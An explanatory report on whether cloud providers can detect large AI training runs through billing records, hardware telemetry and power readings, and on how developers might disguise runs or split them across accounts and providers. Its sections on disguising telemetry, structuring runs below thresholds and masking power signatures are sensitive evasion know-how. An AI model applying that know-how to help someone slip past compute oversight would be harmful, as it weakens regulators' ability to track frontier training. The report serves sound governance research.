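# Can cloud providers reliably detect and classify large AI training runs?

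## What a provider's records show about a customer's computing

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computers in their large data centres, and many developers of advanced AI build their models on them. Under several proposals for regulating AI, the provider would notice when a customer trains a very large model and tell a regulator, without reading the customer's code or data. Whether a provider can do this depends on what its records show and how much of them the customer can change.

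Training is the computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using a large body of data. Its first and usually largest stage is pre-training. Inference is using a finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's replies, without changing the parameters. Both are done on AI chips, processors like Nvidia's H100 that do enormous numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. A big job of either kind needs a cluster, which is many servers joined by a fast internal network. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. Laws that attach duties to large runs use thresholds such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's growth, estimates that training the model Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP.

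Detecting a large training run involves four separate questions: whether the customer could have trained a model above the threshold on the hardware it rented, whether it did so rather than serve a finished model or simulate the weather, how many FLOP the run took, and whether the job was part of a larger run split across accounts or companies. A provider can use an invoice to determine whether the customer could have trained such a model. It needs readings from the hardware to determine whether the customer did, and it usually needs information from outside its own business to learn about the rest of a larger run.

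### Five layers of records

The standard inventory of a provider's records is in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a policy paper that proposes using cloud providers as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. The paper sorts the records into five layers.

| Layer | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP address | Yes | Much of it |
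| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in performance |
| Server | How busy the chips' cores and memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Code and data | Programs, training data, settings | No | Providers normally cannot inspect it, so they have nothing to check |

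Billing records are the most reliable, because the provider assigns the machines and tracks how long the customer has them. They set an upper limit on the computing the customer could have done on those machines, but they reveal little about how much of that capacity it used or what for.

Identity records are much less reliable. Heim and colleagues think identity checks can still work for the very largest customers, because there are so few. They point to banks, which sometimes commission intelligence reports on risky clients and their ultimate owners. Commissioning such reports makes sense for a few dozen customers but would be expensive for thousands.

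A provider would look at cluster and server readings to see what a customer did with its chips. Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs of 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips, with fairly constant utilisation, regular traffic between servers and little traffic with the internet. The traffic between servers is regular because of how engineers divide a model and its data among chips. A customer can make these signs less clear by running the job differently, but that reduces the efficiency of a run that may cost tens of millions of dollars.

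The number of providers that keep such readings is less certain than the table suggests. Heim and colleagues relied on privacy policies and conversations, including six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. In the paper's appendix, they write only that "some" providers already collect power and network readings, though others could do so with existing tools.

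*Workload Intelligence* (Huang, Parayil and colleagues, 2024), a paper written mostly at Microsoft, describes workloads as "essentially opaque" to the cloud platform. The provider typically knows which type of virtual machine (a share of a server that behaves like a separate computer) the customer picked, and perhaps whether that machine may be evicted, but has to infer the rest. Even for internal services such as web search and office software, one major provider had no reliable record of what each job needed. Huang and colleagues surveyed the owners of all 990 of that provider's internal workloads to find out more, but only 188 answered.

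The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether a job could tolerate an interruption, a delay or a move to another region. That depends on what the owner wants, which an invoice doesn't show. They also studied general cloud computing, where the choice of machine reveals little about its use. An order for 20,000 AI chips on one fast network reveals much more. Still, a provider knows almost exactly how much hardware a customer rents but has to infer whether the customer trained a model with it, and Huang and colleagues call the accuracy of the characteristics that cloud platforms now infer "questionable".

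### Bare machines and confidential computing

The provider sees less when a customer rents whole physical machines, known as "bare metal." In an ordinary rental, the provider runs a hypervisor, a layer of software between the hardware and the customer's system, and can take readings there. In a bare metal rental, the customer is responsible for all the software on the server. This matters because the largest AI jobs run on hardware set aside for a single customer, and bare metal is one of the two ways to supply it.

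Heim and colleagues note that on bare-metal servers, a provider has difficulty reading how busy the chips and their memory are. It also has difficulty reading performance counters, the circuits on a chip that count its operations. It still knows what hardware the customer ordered, how many hours the customer had it and how much power it drew. Because it controls the network, it can also measure how much data passes between which servers and when. The provider can still work out whether the customer could have trained a large model, but to judge whether the customer did, it has only power draw and network traffic to go on.

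Confidential computing takes little information away from a provider that wasn't already reading its customers' code or data. It uses a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, to keep code and data unreadable even to the machine's owner. The H100 has this feature. The provider still assigns the chips, bills the hours, supplies the power and carries the traffic.

The same hardware might even provide evidence about a job by confirming a particular fact, such as that the customer did not use a certain data set, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues say that these techniques are not yet fully validated in production, and that verifying training jobs has been explored less than auditing finished models. The customer also has to take part, so a provider could not use the method to find a run that someone wants to hide.

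### From chip-hours to FLOP

Compute accounting turns the records into an estimate of size:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the chip in FLOP per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed the job achieves. The number of chips and the time come from the invoice. The provider can either assume a typical utilisation, which gives what Heim and colleagues call a theoretical estimate, or measure utilisation on the hardware, which gives an empirical one.

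Heim and colleagues also used the formula to calculate how many H100s a customer needs to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 34% utilisation, and got around 60,000. The H100's rated peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic is 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 34% utilisation, each chip delivers 336 trillion FLOP per second, or about 2.6×10^21 FLOP over 90 days (7.776 million seconds), so the run would take about 38,000 chips. Heim and colleagues do not state the peak speed they used, but their figure implies about 630 trillion FLOP per second.

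A customer using 45,000 H100s for 90 days would exceed 10^26 operations at the higher speed but not at the lower one, and the invoice would be the same either way.

The H100 is also no longer the chip most buyers choose. Nvidia's newer B300 now brings in most of the company's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, a report on sales data from January 2026. The B300 has a peak speed of roughly 2,250 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about double that in 8-bit, so the same run needs far fewer chips.

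| Chip and assumed peak speed (FLOP per second) | FLOP per chip in 90 days at 34% | Chips needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 630 trillion (implied by Heim and colleagues) | 1.7×10^21 | 60,000 |
| H100, 989 trillion (16-bit) | 2.6×10^21 | 38,000 |
| B300, about 2,250 trillion (16-bit) | 5.9×10^21 | 17,000 |
| B300, about 4,500 trillion (8-bit) | 1.2×10^22 | 8,400 |

A provider knows which chip it has rented out, but billing records don't show which number format the customer's program uses, and the format alone can double the estimate of computing used. Performance counters would show the format, but Heim and colleagues call such detailed monitoring of an individual customer unusual, and it is hard to do on bare-metal machines.

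Uncertainty about utilisation widens the range of estimates further. A cautious provider that assumed customers might run their H100s at full speed would treat 13,000 of them as enough to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, though a customer would realistically need about three times as many. Power readings can narrow the range, but power draw does not rise in proportion to the work done, so a provider would have to calibrate the relationship for each type of chip.

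Whatever the method, the result is an upper limit on the computing used by any single job. The same chips over the same 90 days could carry one large training run, a dozen small ones or a chatbot with millions of users, and accounting cannot show which of these took place. Telling them apart requires workload classification, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's unsolved problems.

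### A rule with three thresholds

One way around the problem is to classify jobs very coarsely. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a rule in which the provider first identifies the customer and asks what the job is. If the customer declares training, the provider labels the job "training". Otherwise, the provider compares only three quantities with fixed thresholds: the job's total FLOP, its FLOP per second, and the bandwidth between its servers. A job that reaches all three thresholds is labelled "training", a job that reaches one or two is labelled "potentially training" and may be inspected, and a job that reaches none is labelled "non-training".

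Seferis and Fist prefer to flag too much. They suggest a threshold of 10^24 total FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 at which a 2023 US executive order required reports, so that the provider still detects the parts of a divided run when it adds them up. They set the rate threshold low enough that a customer who stays under it would need three to four years to train a frontier model. They assume that a developer wants a new model within about 18 months, and that one who needs three years or more will have fallen too far behind to matter. The bandwidth threshold corresponds to the speed of the best connections between AI chips.

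A strength of the rule is that adding decoy activity to a training job only raises the totals and does not remove the FLOP that the training needs. However, Seferis and Fist defend the rule by reasoning through cases and did not run it on actual jobs.

At the H100's peak speed, 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours, or 390 chips running for a month. A steady service on 100 chips reaches that total in under four months, if the provider treats it as one continuous job. The rate threshold is hardly more selective, since about 1,070 H100s or 470 B300s at peak speed would reach 10^26 FLOP in three years. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The Decoder reported that the world's stock in January was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 14,000 clusters above the rate threshold.

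Bandwidth may not rule out many customers either. Seferis and Fist don't specify whether the provider should use the network's capacity or the traffic it carries. If it uses capacity, any customer with two servers on a modern AI cluster could count as "potentially training".

They accept false alarms because only a few companies can afford frontier training, so needless inspections would be a small burden. But the thresholds are far below frontier scale, and many more companies operate at that level. Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI computing takes place outside the top laboratories. Its likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run openly available models, and makers of image generators, recommender systems and biology tools.

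### Why large inference customers get caught

None of the three thresholds separates inference from training. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter to process one token (a word or part of a word), and training takes about 6. Inference with a model of 100 billion parameters therefore reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 5 trillion tokens. An estimate from billing records reaches that total sooner, because it counts idle chips at the same rate as busy ones.

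Training and inference hardware also look alike. When Epoch AI modelled what it takes to serve Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, it assumed Nvidia racks with 72 linked chips each. About seven such racks would exceed the rate threshold if their chips ran at the B300's speed. A large inference service on a fast network could exceed all three thresholds, and the rule would then label it "training", without the qualifier "potentially".

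This group of customers is growing fast. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Li found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that newer chips serve models better than their FLOP per second would suggest. The 2.6-fold figure is more relevant to a rule that counts FLOP. A service that rents the equivalent of 160 H100s and grows at that pace will pass 1,070 within about two years without training anything.

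A provider learns almost nothing from the thresholds about its biggest customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, and that the company uses it for research and training and to serve around a billion people. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A provider already knows that customers of this size could train a model above 10^26 FLOP, but it would still have to find out which of their chips are training one at a given moment.

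The threshold on total computing is set low to catch the parts of a divided training run, and the threshold on the rate of computing is set low to catch a frontier model trained slowly. Raising them enough to exclude most inference services would let more of these runs go undetected. If the thresholds stay where they are, the provider needs hardware readings to distinguish the training jobs from the other workloads it flags.

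## Telling training from other work with hardware measurements

After flagging a customer for the size of its order, a provider still has to find out what the chips are doing. It can look at telemetry, the hardware's continuous readings of power draw, memory use and utilisation. In experiments on up to eight chips, software that learned from such readings recognised ordinary training nearly every time. There is much less evidence for clusters of tens of thousands of chips, which matter most to regulators.

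### Why training leaves a physical trace

Training repeats one short cycle, called an iteration, many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run the model on a batch of data. In the backward pass, they work back through the model to calculate how a change in each parameter would affect the model's errors, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. They then update the parameters. Inference consists only of forward passes, so training takes about three times as many FLOP per token.

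A provider can't use that ratio directly, because it doesn't know how many tokens a job has processed. The balance between arithmetic and memory traffic isn't a reliable sign of training either. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) calculated this balance for 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, and 101 fell within the range typical of training.

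The timing of the steps is more distinctive. Chips briefly draw less power while they update the parameters, because they are mostly moving numbers in and out of memory. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current flowing into an H200 and found that this update was the clearest sign of training (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026).

A large cluster adds a second signal, a drop in power each time its chips exchange data. Each chip handles part of the work, and the chips have to combine their results before the next iteration can begin. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) model this as a drop of about 30%, roughly once a second. On a single chip, which has nothing to synchronise with, they measured a change of only a few watts out of about 370. Because thousands of chips pause together, the power draw of a whole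 building can rise and fall with one training run. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), a briefing for data-centre operators, describes large swings every few seconds and steep drops when a cluster stops to save its progress.

Most inference has no such rhythm. A chatbot service adds and removes users' requests at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. Prompt processing is the kind of inference most likely to be mistaken for training, because the chip processes a long text all at once and works about as hard as it does in a forward pass during training. Some companies run prompt processing on separate servers. Offline jobs that run thousands of documents through a model can also settle into a regular cycle.

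### Accuracy in small experiments

In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited an accuracy of 95% as evidence that workload classification could work. The figure comes from Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, who used readings from the MIT SuperCloud, a research cluster, to identify the type of neural network that a job was running. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the 3,430 labelled jobs in the data set as AI training jobs, so the 95% does not measure how well software can separate training from inference. Weiss and colleagues also divided the readings by chip and not by job. Their software could learn from one chip and be tested on another chip from the same job, which makes the task easier.

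Heim and colleagues gave three reasons for caution. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers use. They had tested few types and sizes of hardware. And an error rate of 5% might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether hardware measurements can distinguish training from other work, as a regulator would need to do. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200, for a total of about 117 chip-hours. Of these jobs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips supply without slowing the job down. A classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, then sorted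 the readings into categories, 30 seconds at a time.

The classifier was 98.2% accurate. It flagged 98.9% of real training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work (its false positive rate). Accuracy on undisguised jobs stayed above 99% when Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on a chip model they had left out of the examples it learned from, which is useful because providers keep buying new chips.

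The method depends on readings that the customer can't alter, so a provider can't rely on it for bare-metal servers, where the customer could report false values. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. However, their inference recordings covered only the processing of prompts, not the generation of replies.

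Both teams also tested disguised training, in which someone changes how the program runs so that its readings look more like those of other work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier averaged 95.2% accuracy on kinds of disguise that were not among its examples. Accuracy fell to 43% in the worst case, where the adversary had studied an earlier version of the classifier. When disguised jobs ran on several chips, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of each kind. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught at least 99% of three unfamiliar disguises but only 48% to 88% of a fourth. Adding a separate check for the parameter update raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98%. Their disguises also cut the speed of training by 28% to 69%, a serious slowdown for a run that occupies a large cluster for months.

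### Checking what customers declare

Heim and colleagues propose that providers combine hardware readings with information from the customer. The provider first lists the hardware configurations it rents out that could train a frontier model efficiently. It runs or simulates known jobs on each configuration, collects the readings, and uses them to set thresholds or train a classifier. When a customer wants one of these configurations, the provider checks the customer's identity and asks what the hardware is for. It then checks the answer against readings from the customer's job and investigates further if the classifier is unsure.

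If a customer declares that it is training a model, the provider only has to check the size of the run. The classifier matters when a customer declares some other kind of work. The declaration also makes classification easier, because the provider can compare the readings with one specific claim.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a strict version of this idea. He recorded the current drawn by one H200 while it did its declared work of generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. A monitor, which needed no examples of training, then raised an alarm whenever the current stopped resembling those recordings. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 short episodes of training among declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

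The chip was idle for 8.35 of those 8.8 hours, and an idle chip is easy to tell from one that is training. It served a model for only about 28 minutes. There were no false alarms in that time, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as six an hour.

The monitor's accuracy also depends on its recordings. When Kimpson left out the idle chip, the monitor was in alarm for almost all of the idle time, so an inspector would soon notice the mistake. Other gaps were harder to spot. With one incomplete set, the monitor missed all 188 episodes but raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working. Recordings that contained some training could cause the same failure. A brief recording from a single day led to alarms on 29% of the same work on other days. Kimpson recommends supervising the recordings, spreading them over several days, and regularly running known training to check whether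 the monitor raises an alarm.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. A cloud customer might change its model or software every few weeks, and each change could require new recordings. Kimpson did not test how quickly that burden grows.

### How many flags would be false

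Even a small error rate is a problem when few customers are training. Suppose 10 of a provider's 1,000 large customers are training a model, and Rahman and Tajdari's error rates apply to each customer.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Not training | 30 | 960 | 990 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The classifier finds nearly all the training, but three out of four flags are wrong. Declarations raise the share of wrong flags, because the provider no longer has to look for the honest customers. If nine of the ten declare their training, the provider is looking for one customer among the remaining 991 and still gets about 30 false flags.

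But Rahman and Tajdari measured these rates on 30-second stretches, and a day contains 2,880 of them. At a rate of 3.06%, a provider would wrongly flag a customer that never trains about 88 times a day, too often to act on each flag. The provider could instead wait until most of a day's stretches looked like training, which would eliminate nearly all the false flags if the errors were random.

The errors are probably not random. Kimpson tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on his own recordings, made with a somewhat different set-up. The version trained on examples of disguises labelled every stretch of prompt reading as training. The version without those examples mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt reading but completely missed one of three runs in which training shared the chip with inference. The first version would constantly flag a customer whose servers only read prompts,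 and taking more readings would not help. The provider would have to add such services to the classifier's examples or ask the customer about them.

Repeated readings work well when errors are independent, as Kimpson and colleagues found in their simulation of a building's power supply. They set their detector to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods, or almost three a day. When they combined the evidence from a whole day, they got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. They caution that false alarms in a real building could be less independent than the simulated ones.

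The number of chips raises a similar problem. If each of 10,000 chips independently raised one alarm every 8.8 hours, a provider would get more than 1,100 alarms an hour and would not investigate each one. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy in the same way at once, so the provider could ignore isolated alarms and react only when a large part of a cluster raised them together. However, chips serving the same model could still raise the same false alarm together.

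People have to resolve the remaining cases by asking the customers about them. Forty enquiries are manageable for a provider with 1,000 large customers, and Heim and colleagues compare them to a bank's questions about a suspicious payment. If the answers and supporting evidence cleared nine in ten of the 30 wrongly flagged customers, three would be left alongside the ten that were training. If the provider had to send every flag straight to a regulator, it would report all 30 wrongly flagged customers.

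### Larger clusters and smoother power

None of these measurements comes from a cluster near frontier scale. Rahman and Tajdari used servers with at most eight chips, and the other two experiments used one chip. A larger run should in some ways be easier to recognise, because synchronisation produces a stronger signal as the number of chips grows, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out. Disguises also worked worst on jobs that used several chips.

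Ordinary customers may be the greater difficulty. Rahman and Tajdari did not test routine data processing or inference for many simultaneous users, which is what the largest inference customers run, so the false positive rate for a commercial cloud could be higher or lower than 3.06%. Providers could measure it because they have the clusters and the customers. Outside researchers lack the data because operators keep it confidential.

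Kimpson and colleagues therefore had to simulate their building. In the simulation, their detector recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of power readings. It caught 87% of runs within a day against the most effective disguise they tried. In a small test, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train an equally good model. The detector needs at least two power readings a second, and with one a second it recognised only a third of the runs. It searched only for cycles lasting roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Uptime Institute's description of swings every few seconds suggests that some ordinary runs have longer cycles, so a provider would have to search a wider range.

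Data-centre and grid operators are already working to smooth these swings, which cause problems for the electricity supply. An energy store can charge while the chips synchronise and discharge while they compute, so a meter at the edge of the site records a nearly constant load. In the simulation, removing half of the swing lowered detection by at most two percentage points, but removing 90% or more could cut it to between 45% and 63%.

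If an outside inspector has only one meter, on the building's supply, energy storage between that meter and the chips could mask the signal even if nobody intends to hide it. A cloud provider runs the building, so it can measure power between the storage and the chips. It needs meters close to the chips anyway, because a reading for the whole building doesn't show which customer is training.

### Reinforcement learning looks mostly like inference

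The experiments also concentrated on training with fixed data. After pre-training, developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, especially to improve a model's reasoning. The model generates many attempts at a task, the developer's software scores them, and the chips update the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and developers run it with the same software that serves finished models to users.

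Generation takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured it at 49% of each training step, or 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65% to 72%. For the two models in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generation took 81% and 87% of the time in the main stage of reinforcement learning, although the larger model spent more time on updates than on generation in a short earlier stage. *SortedRL* (2026) predicts that generation will take up an even larger share as models learn longer tasks, such as those of AI agents.

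A typical step in that main stage lasted nearly 8 minutes for the smaller Cantonese model and 15 minutes for the larger one. Everything other than generation, including the updates, took only one and a half to two minutes of each step. A classifier that judged 30 seconds at a time would therefore label most of the run as inference, even if it made no mistakes. Over a whole day, a provider would have about 100 to 190 chances to see the updates. To catch the run this way, it would have to flag customers whose readings only occasionally looked like training. It could then no longer avoid false flags by waiting until most of a day's readings looked like training.

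Reinforcement learning complicates compute accounting too. Memory speed limits how fast a chip can generate text, so an hour of generation usually involves fewer FLOP than an hour of updates. A provider that applied the utilisation of updates to the whole run would overestimate its compute. If the provider counted only the periods that its classifier labelled as training, it would leave out all the generation, which would be an error only if the law counts generation as part of the training run.

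## Training runs split across accounts and providers

A developer that wanted to stay below a compute threshold could divide one training run into several jobs and place them in different accounts or with different companies. Policy papers call this compute structuring, after a practice in finance. US banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, so someone with $30,000 to hide might pay it in as four deposits of $7,500. Banks look for this by adding up what each customer deposits, and a cloud provider could add up training jobs in much the same way. The provider also has an advantage over the bank, because the parts of a training run all have to change the same model, while separate deposits need no connection with one another.

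The developer can run the parts one after another, with each job continuing to train the model from the previous one. Seferis and Fist consider this the easiest way to split a run because it requires almost no change to the engineering. The developer can also run the parts at the same time, with each site training its own copy of the model on a share of the data and regularly exchanging updates with the other sites to keep the copies alike. Training in parallel is faster, but the sites have to communicate throughout the run.

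Heim and colleagues think detecting a split training run is fairly straightforward if all its parts run at one provider, because that provider has all the records. If the run is split across several providers, each would see only its own part.

### Adding the jobs together

Seferis and Fist propose a rule for finding split runs. It starts from the jobs that their three-threshold rule has labelled as possible training:

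1. The provider collects all of a customer's possible training jobs, both running and planned.
2. It adds up the FLOP of jobs that follow one another.
3. It adds up the FLOP of jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data.
4. It adds the two kinds together, in case the customer has split a run both ways.

After each addition, the provider compares the total with the legal threshold. It also divides the total by the time taken and compares the result with a rate limit. If either figure is too high, the provider marks the customer for inspection.

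Suppose a customer runs three 60-day jobs of 4×10^25 FLOP each, and the legal threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A rate limit of 10^26 FLOP over three years is about 1.1×10^18 FLOP per second.

| | Total FLOP | FLOP per second | Above the threshold? | Above the rate limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One job | 4×10^25 | 7.7×10^18 | No | Yes |
| Three jobs in a row | 1.2×10^26 | 7.7×10^18 | Yes | Yes |
| Three jobs at once | 1.2×10^26 | 2.3×10^19 | Yes | Yes |

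The total exceeds the threshold only when the provider adds the jobs together, but each job alone runs at about seven times the rate limit. Even if the customer had split the jobs among three companies that shared no information, each company would have found a job above the limit. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the rate as well as the total.

A provider that estimated compute from invoices might not need to add the jobs together either. If the chips ran at 34% utilisation and the provider assumed full utilisation, it would count each job as nearly 1.2×10^26 FLOP.

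The rate limit's drawback is that it catches many other customers. Adding up the jobs helps the provider decide whom to ask first, but it doesn't show that the jobs trained the same model. A laboratory that trained twelve unrelated models of 10^25 FLOP each would reach the same total as the customer in the example. An inspector would have to ask both what they had trained.

Adding jobs together matters more when they run at the same time, because their combined rate can exceed a limit that none of them reaches alone. The provider then has to rely on the data that passes between the jobs. Seferis and Fist would set the limit on this traffic by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of updates in a run, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude.

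### How many companies could host a large run

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can run frontier training. The market has since grown. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests companies renting out AI chips, tracked 209 of them for *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025), up from 124 a year earlier.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* recommended only 37 of the 85 companies it covered, and gave only six one of its top two ratings. The ratings measure quality rather than size, but large clusters are hard to run. In March 2025, CoreWeave was the only company outside the hyperscalers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, that SemiAnalysis knew had experience of running more than 10,000 H100s reliably.

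Ownership of AI computing power has also become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The other 29% is still more than 4 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. A training run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days takes 38,000 to 60,000 H100s. Some of the 4 million belong to AI developers that use the chips themselves, but Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave alone has 850 megawatts of active capacity. That is enough to power about 600,000 H100s, assuming 700 watts per chip, doubled to allow for cooling and other equipment.

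"Fewer than ten" is therefore probably still right for the very largest runs, but it may be too low for runs just above 10^26 FLOP. More companies will also be able to do runs of that size as newer chips arrive, because each run will need fewer chips.

### Would a split run need more than ten providers?

Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that a well-chosen threshold would discourage splitting. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If lawmakers set the threshold just above the compute used to train the largest existing models, the next generation will exceed it about tenfold. To keep every part below the threshold, a developer would then need more than ten providers with enough chips, and would have to avoid detection by all of them.

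This works only if developers jump from below the threshold to ten times above it, and they haven't. Grok 4 took about five times 10^26 FLOP, so splitting it into six equal parts would have kept each part below the threshold. A run of 1.5×10^26 FLOP would need only two.

The argument becomes stronger as frontier runs grow, and Epoch AI reports that they have grown about fivefold a year. A run of 2.5×10^27 FLOP would have to be split into more than 25 parts to stay under the threshold. A fixed threshold therefore makes splitting hard for frontier developers but offers little protection against a developer that wants a model just above the threshold. To detect that developer, the provider would have to rely on the rate limit and on information from other companies.

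### Identities and shared reports

The rule adds up each customer's jobs, so it can fail if a provider doesn't recognize that two accounts have the same owner. The problem is greater when a run is split across providers, because each has only its own records. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using a code instead of the customer's name. The totals would be right only if every provider gave the same customer the same code, which would require them to agree on who the customer is.

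Heim and colleagues note that providers already exchange customer information to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk. Reports on training runs are more sensitive. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own models as well as renting out chips, and they could use a shared list of large jobs to work out what their rivals are planning. Heim and colleagues therefore want a system that protects commercial secrets and takes account of antitrust law.

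Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle is political, since the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a procedure. Even close allies have struggled with less demanding agreements. Heim and colleagues point out, for example, that the European Court of Justice has overturned two arrangements for sending personal data from the EU to the United States.

Providers also cannot treat a customer as suspicious just because it uses several cloud companies. OpenAI rents its chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Shared reports would have to make it possible to tell a split run from this ordinary way of buying computing.

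### Developers who can wait

The rate limit works only if developers are in a hurry. Seferis and Fist assume that they are, and put a typical run at about 100 days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* supports the assumption that developers are in a hurry. Frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year and could last a full year by around 2029, but Epoch AI thinks runs longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions.

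A developer that doesn't need to compete with the best models can accept slower training or wait for better training methods. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about two thirds each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 in two years, and its developer wouldn't need to split the run. They recommend that regulators review the thresholds regularly.

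### Training over slow connections

Training one model across many distant sites used to be impractical because of the traffic between them. In ordinary training, copies of the model exchange updates after every step, and each update is about as large as the model. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

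Low-communication training reduces the traffic between sites in two main ways. A site can take many training steps on its own and then send a single combined update. With DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, sites took up to 500 steps between updates and the model was only slightly worse. Sites can also compress their updates by rounding the numbers and sending only the most important changes. They save what they leave out and add it to a later update.

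*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public run of this kind. Participants joined and left as they liked, and about 17 contributed at any one time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained a model of 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. They typically trained for 20 minutes, then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds. The finished model scored 67.1% on a widely used knowledge test, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023.

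At 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, the run took about 4.8×10^23 FLOP. Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much.

In a newer and even smaller run, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using about 2.6×10^22 FLOP. The run used 330 contributed machines for 40 days, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and achieved 63% of the efficiency of a centralized H100 cluster. A cloud provider has no records of chips that people keep at home, so it could not include them in any total.

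Covenant-72B also shows how little traffic a provider might see. The participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold, so each sent over 4,000 times less data than it would have by sending a full update after every step. Each participant sent about 2 gigabytes every 21 minutes and also had to download the others' updates. Seferis and Fist argue that a frontier model would still produce large, regular transfers after a reduction of 1,000 times or more. They may be right, since a larger model needs larger updates. But a provider that lowered its limit enough to catch such transfers would probably also flag customers who copy data sets or backups between sites.

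### Fewer connections, but just as many chips

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) worry that these methods make it much more practical to split a run among cloud providers. A provider could look at how much data a customer exchanges with outside addresses, but would struggle to interpret the traffic without information from the company at the other end. They think a customer could probably disguise the pattern, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try. They also found that work on identity checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with the risk.

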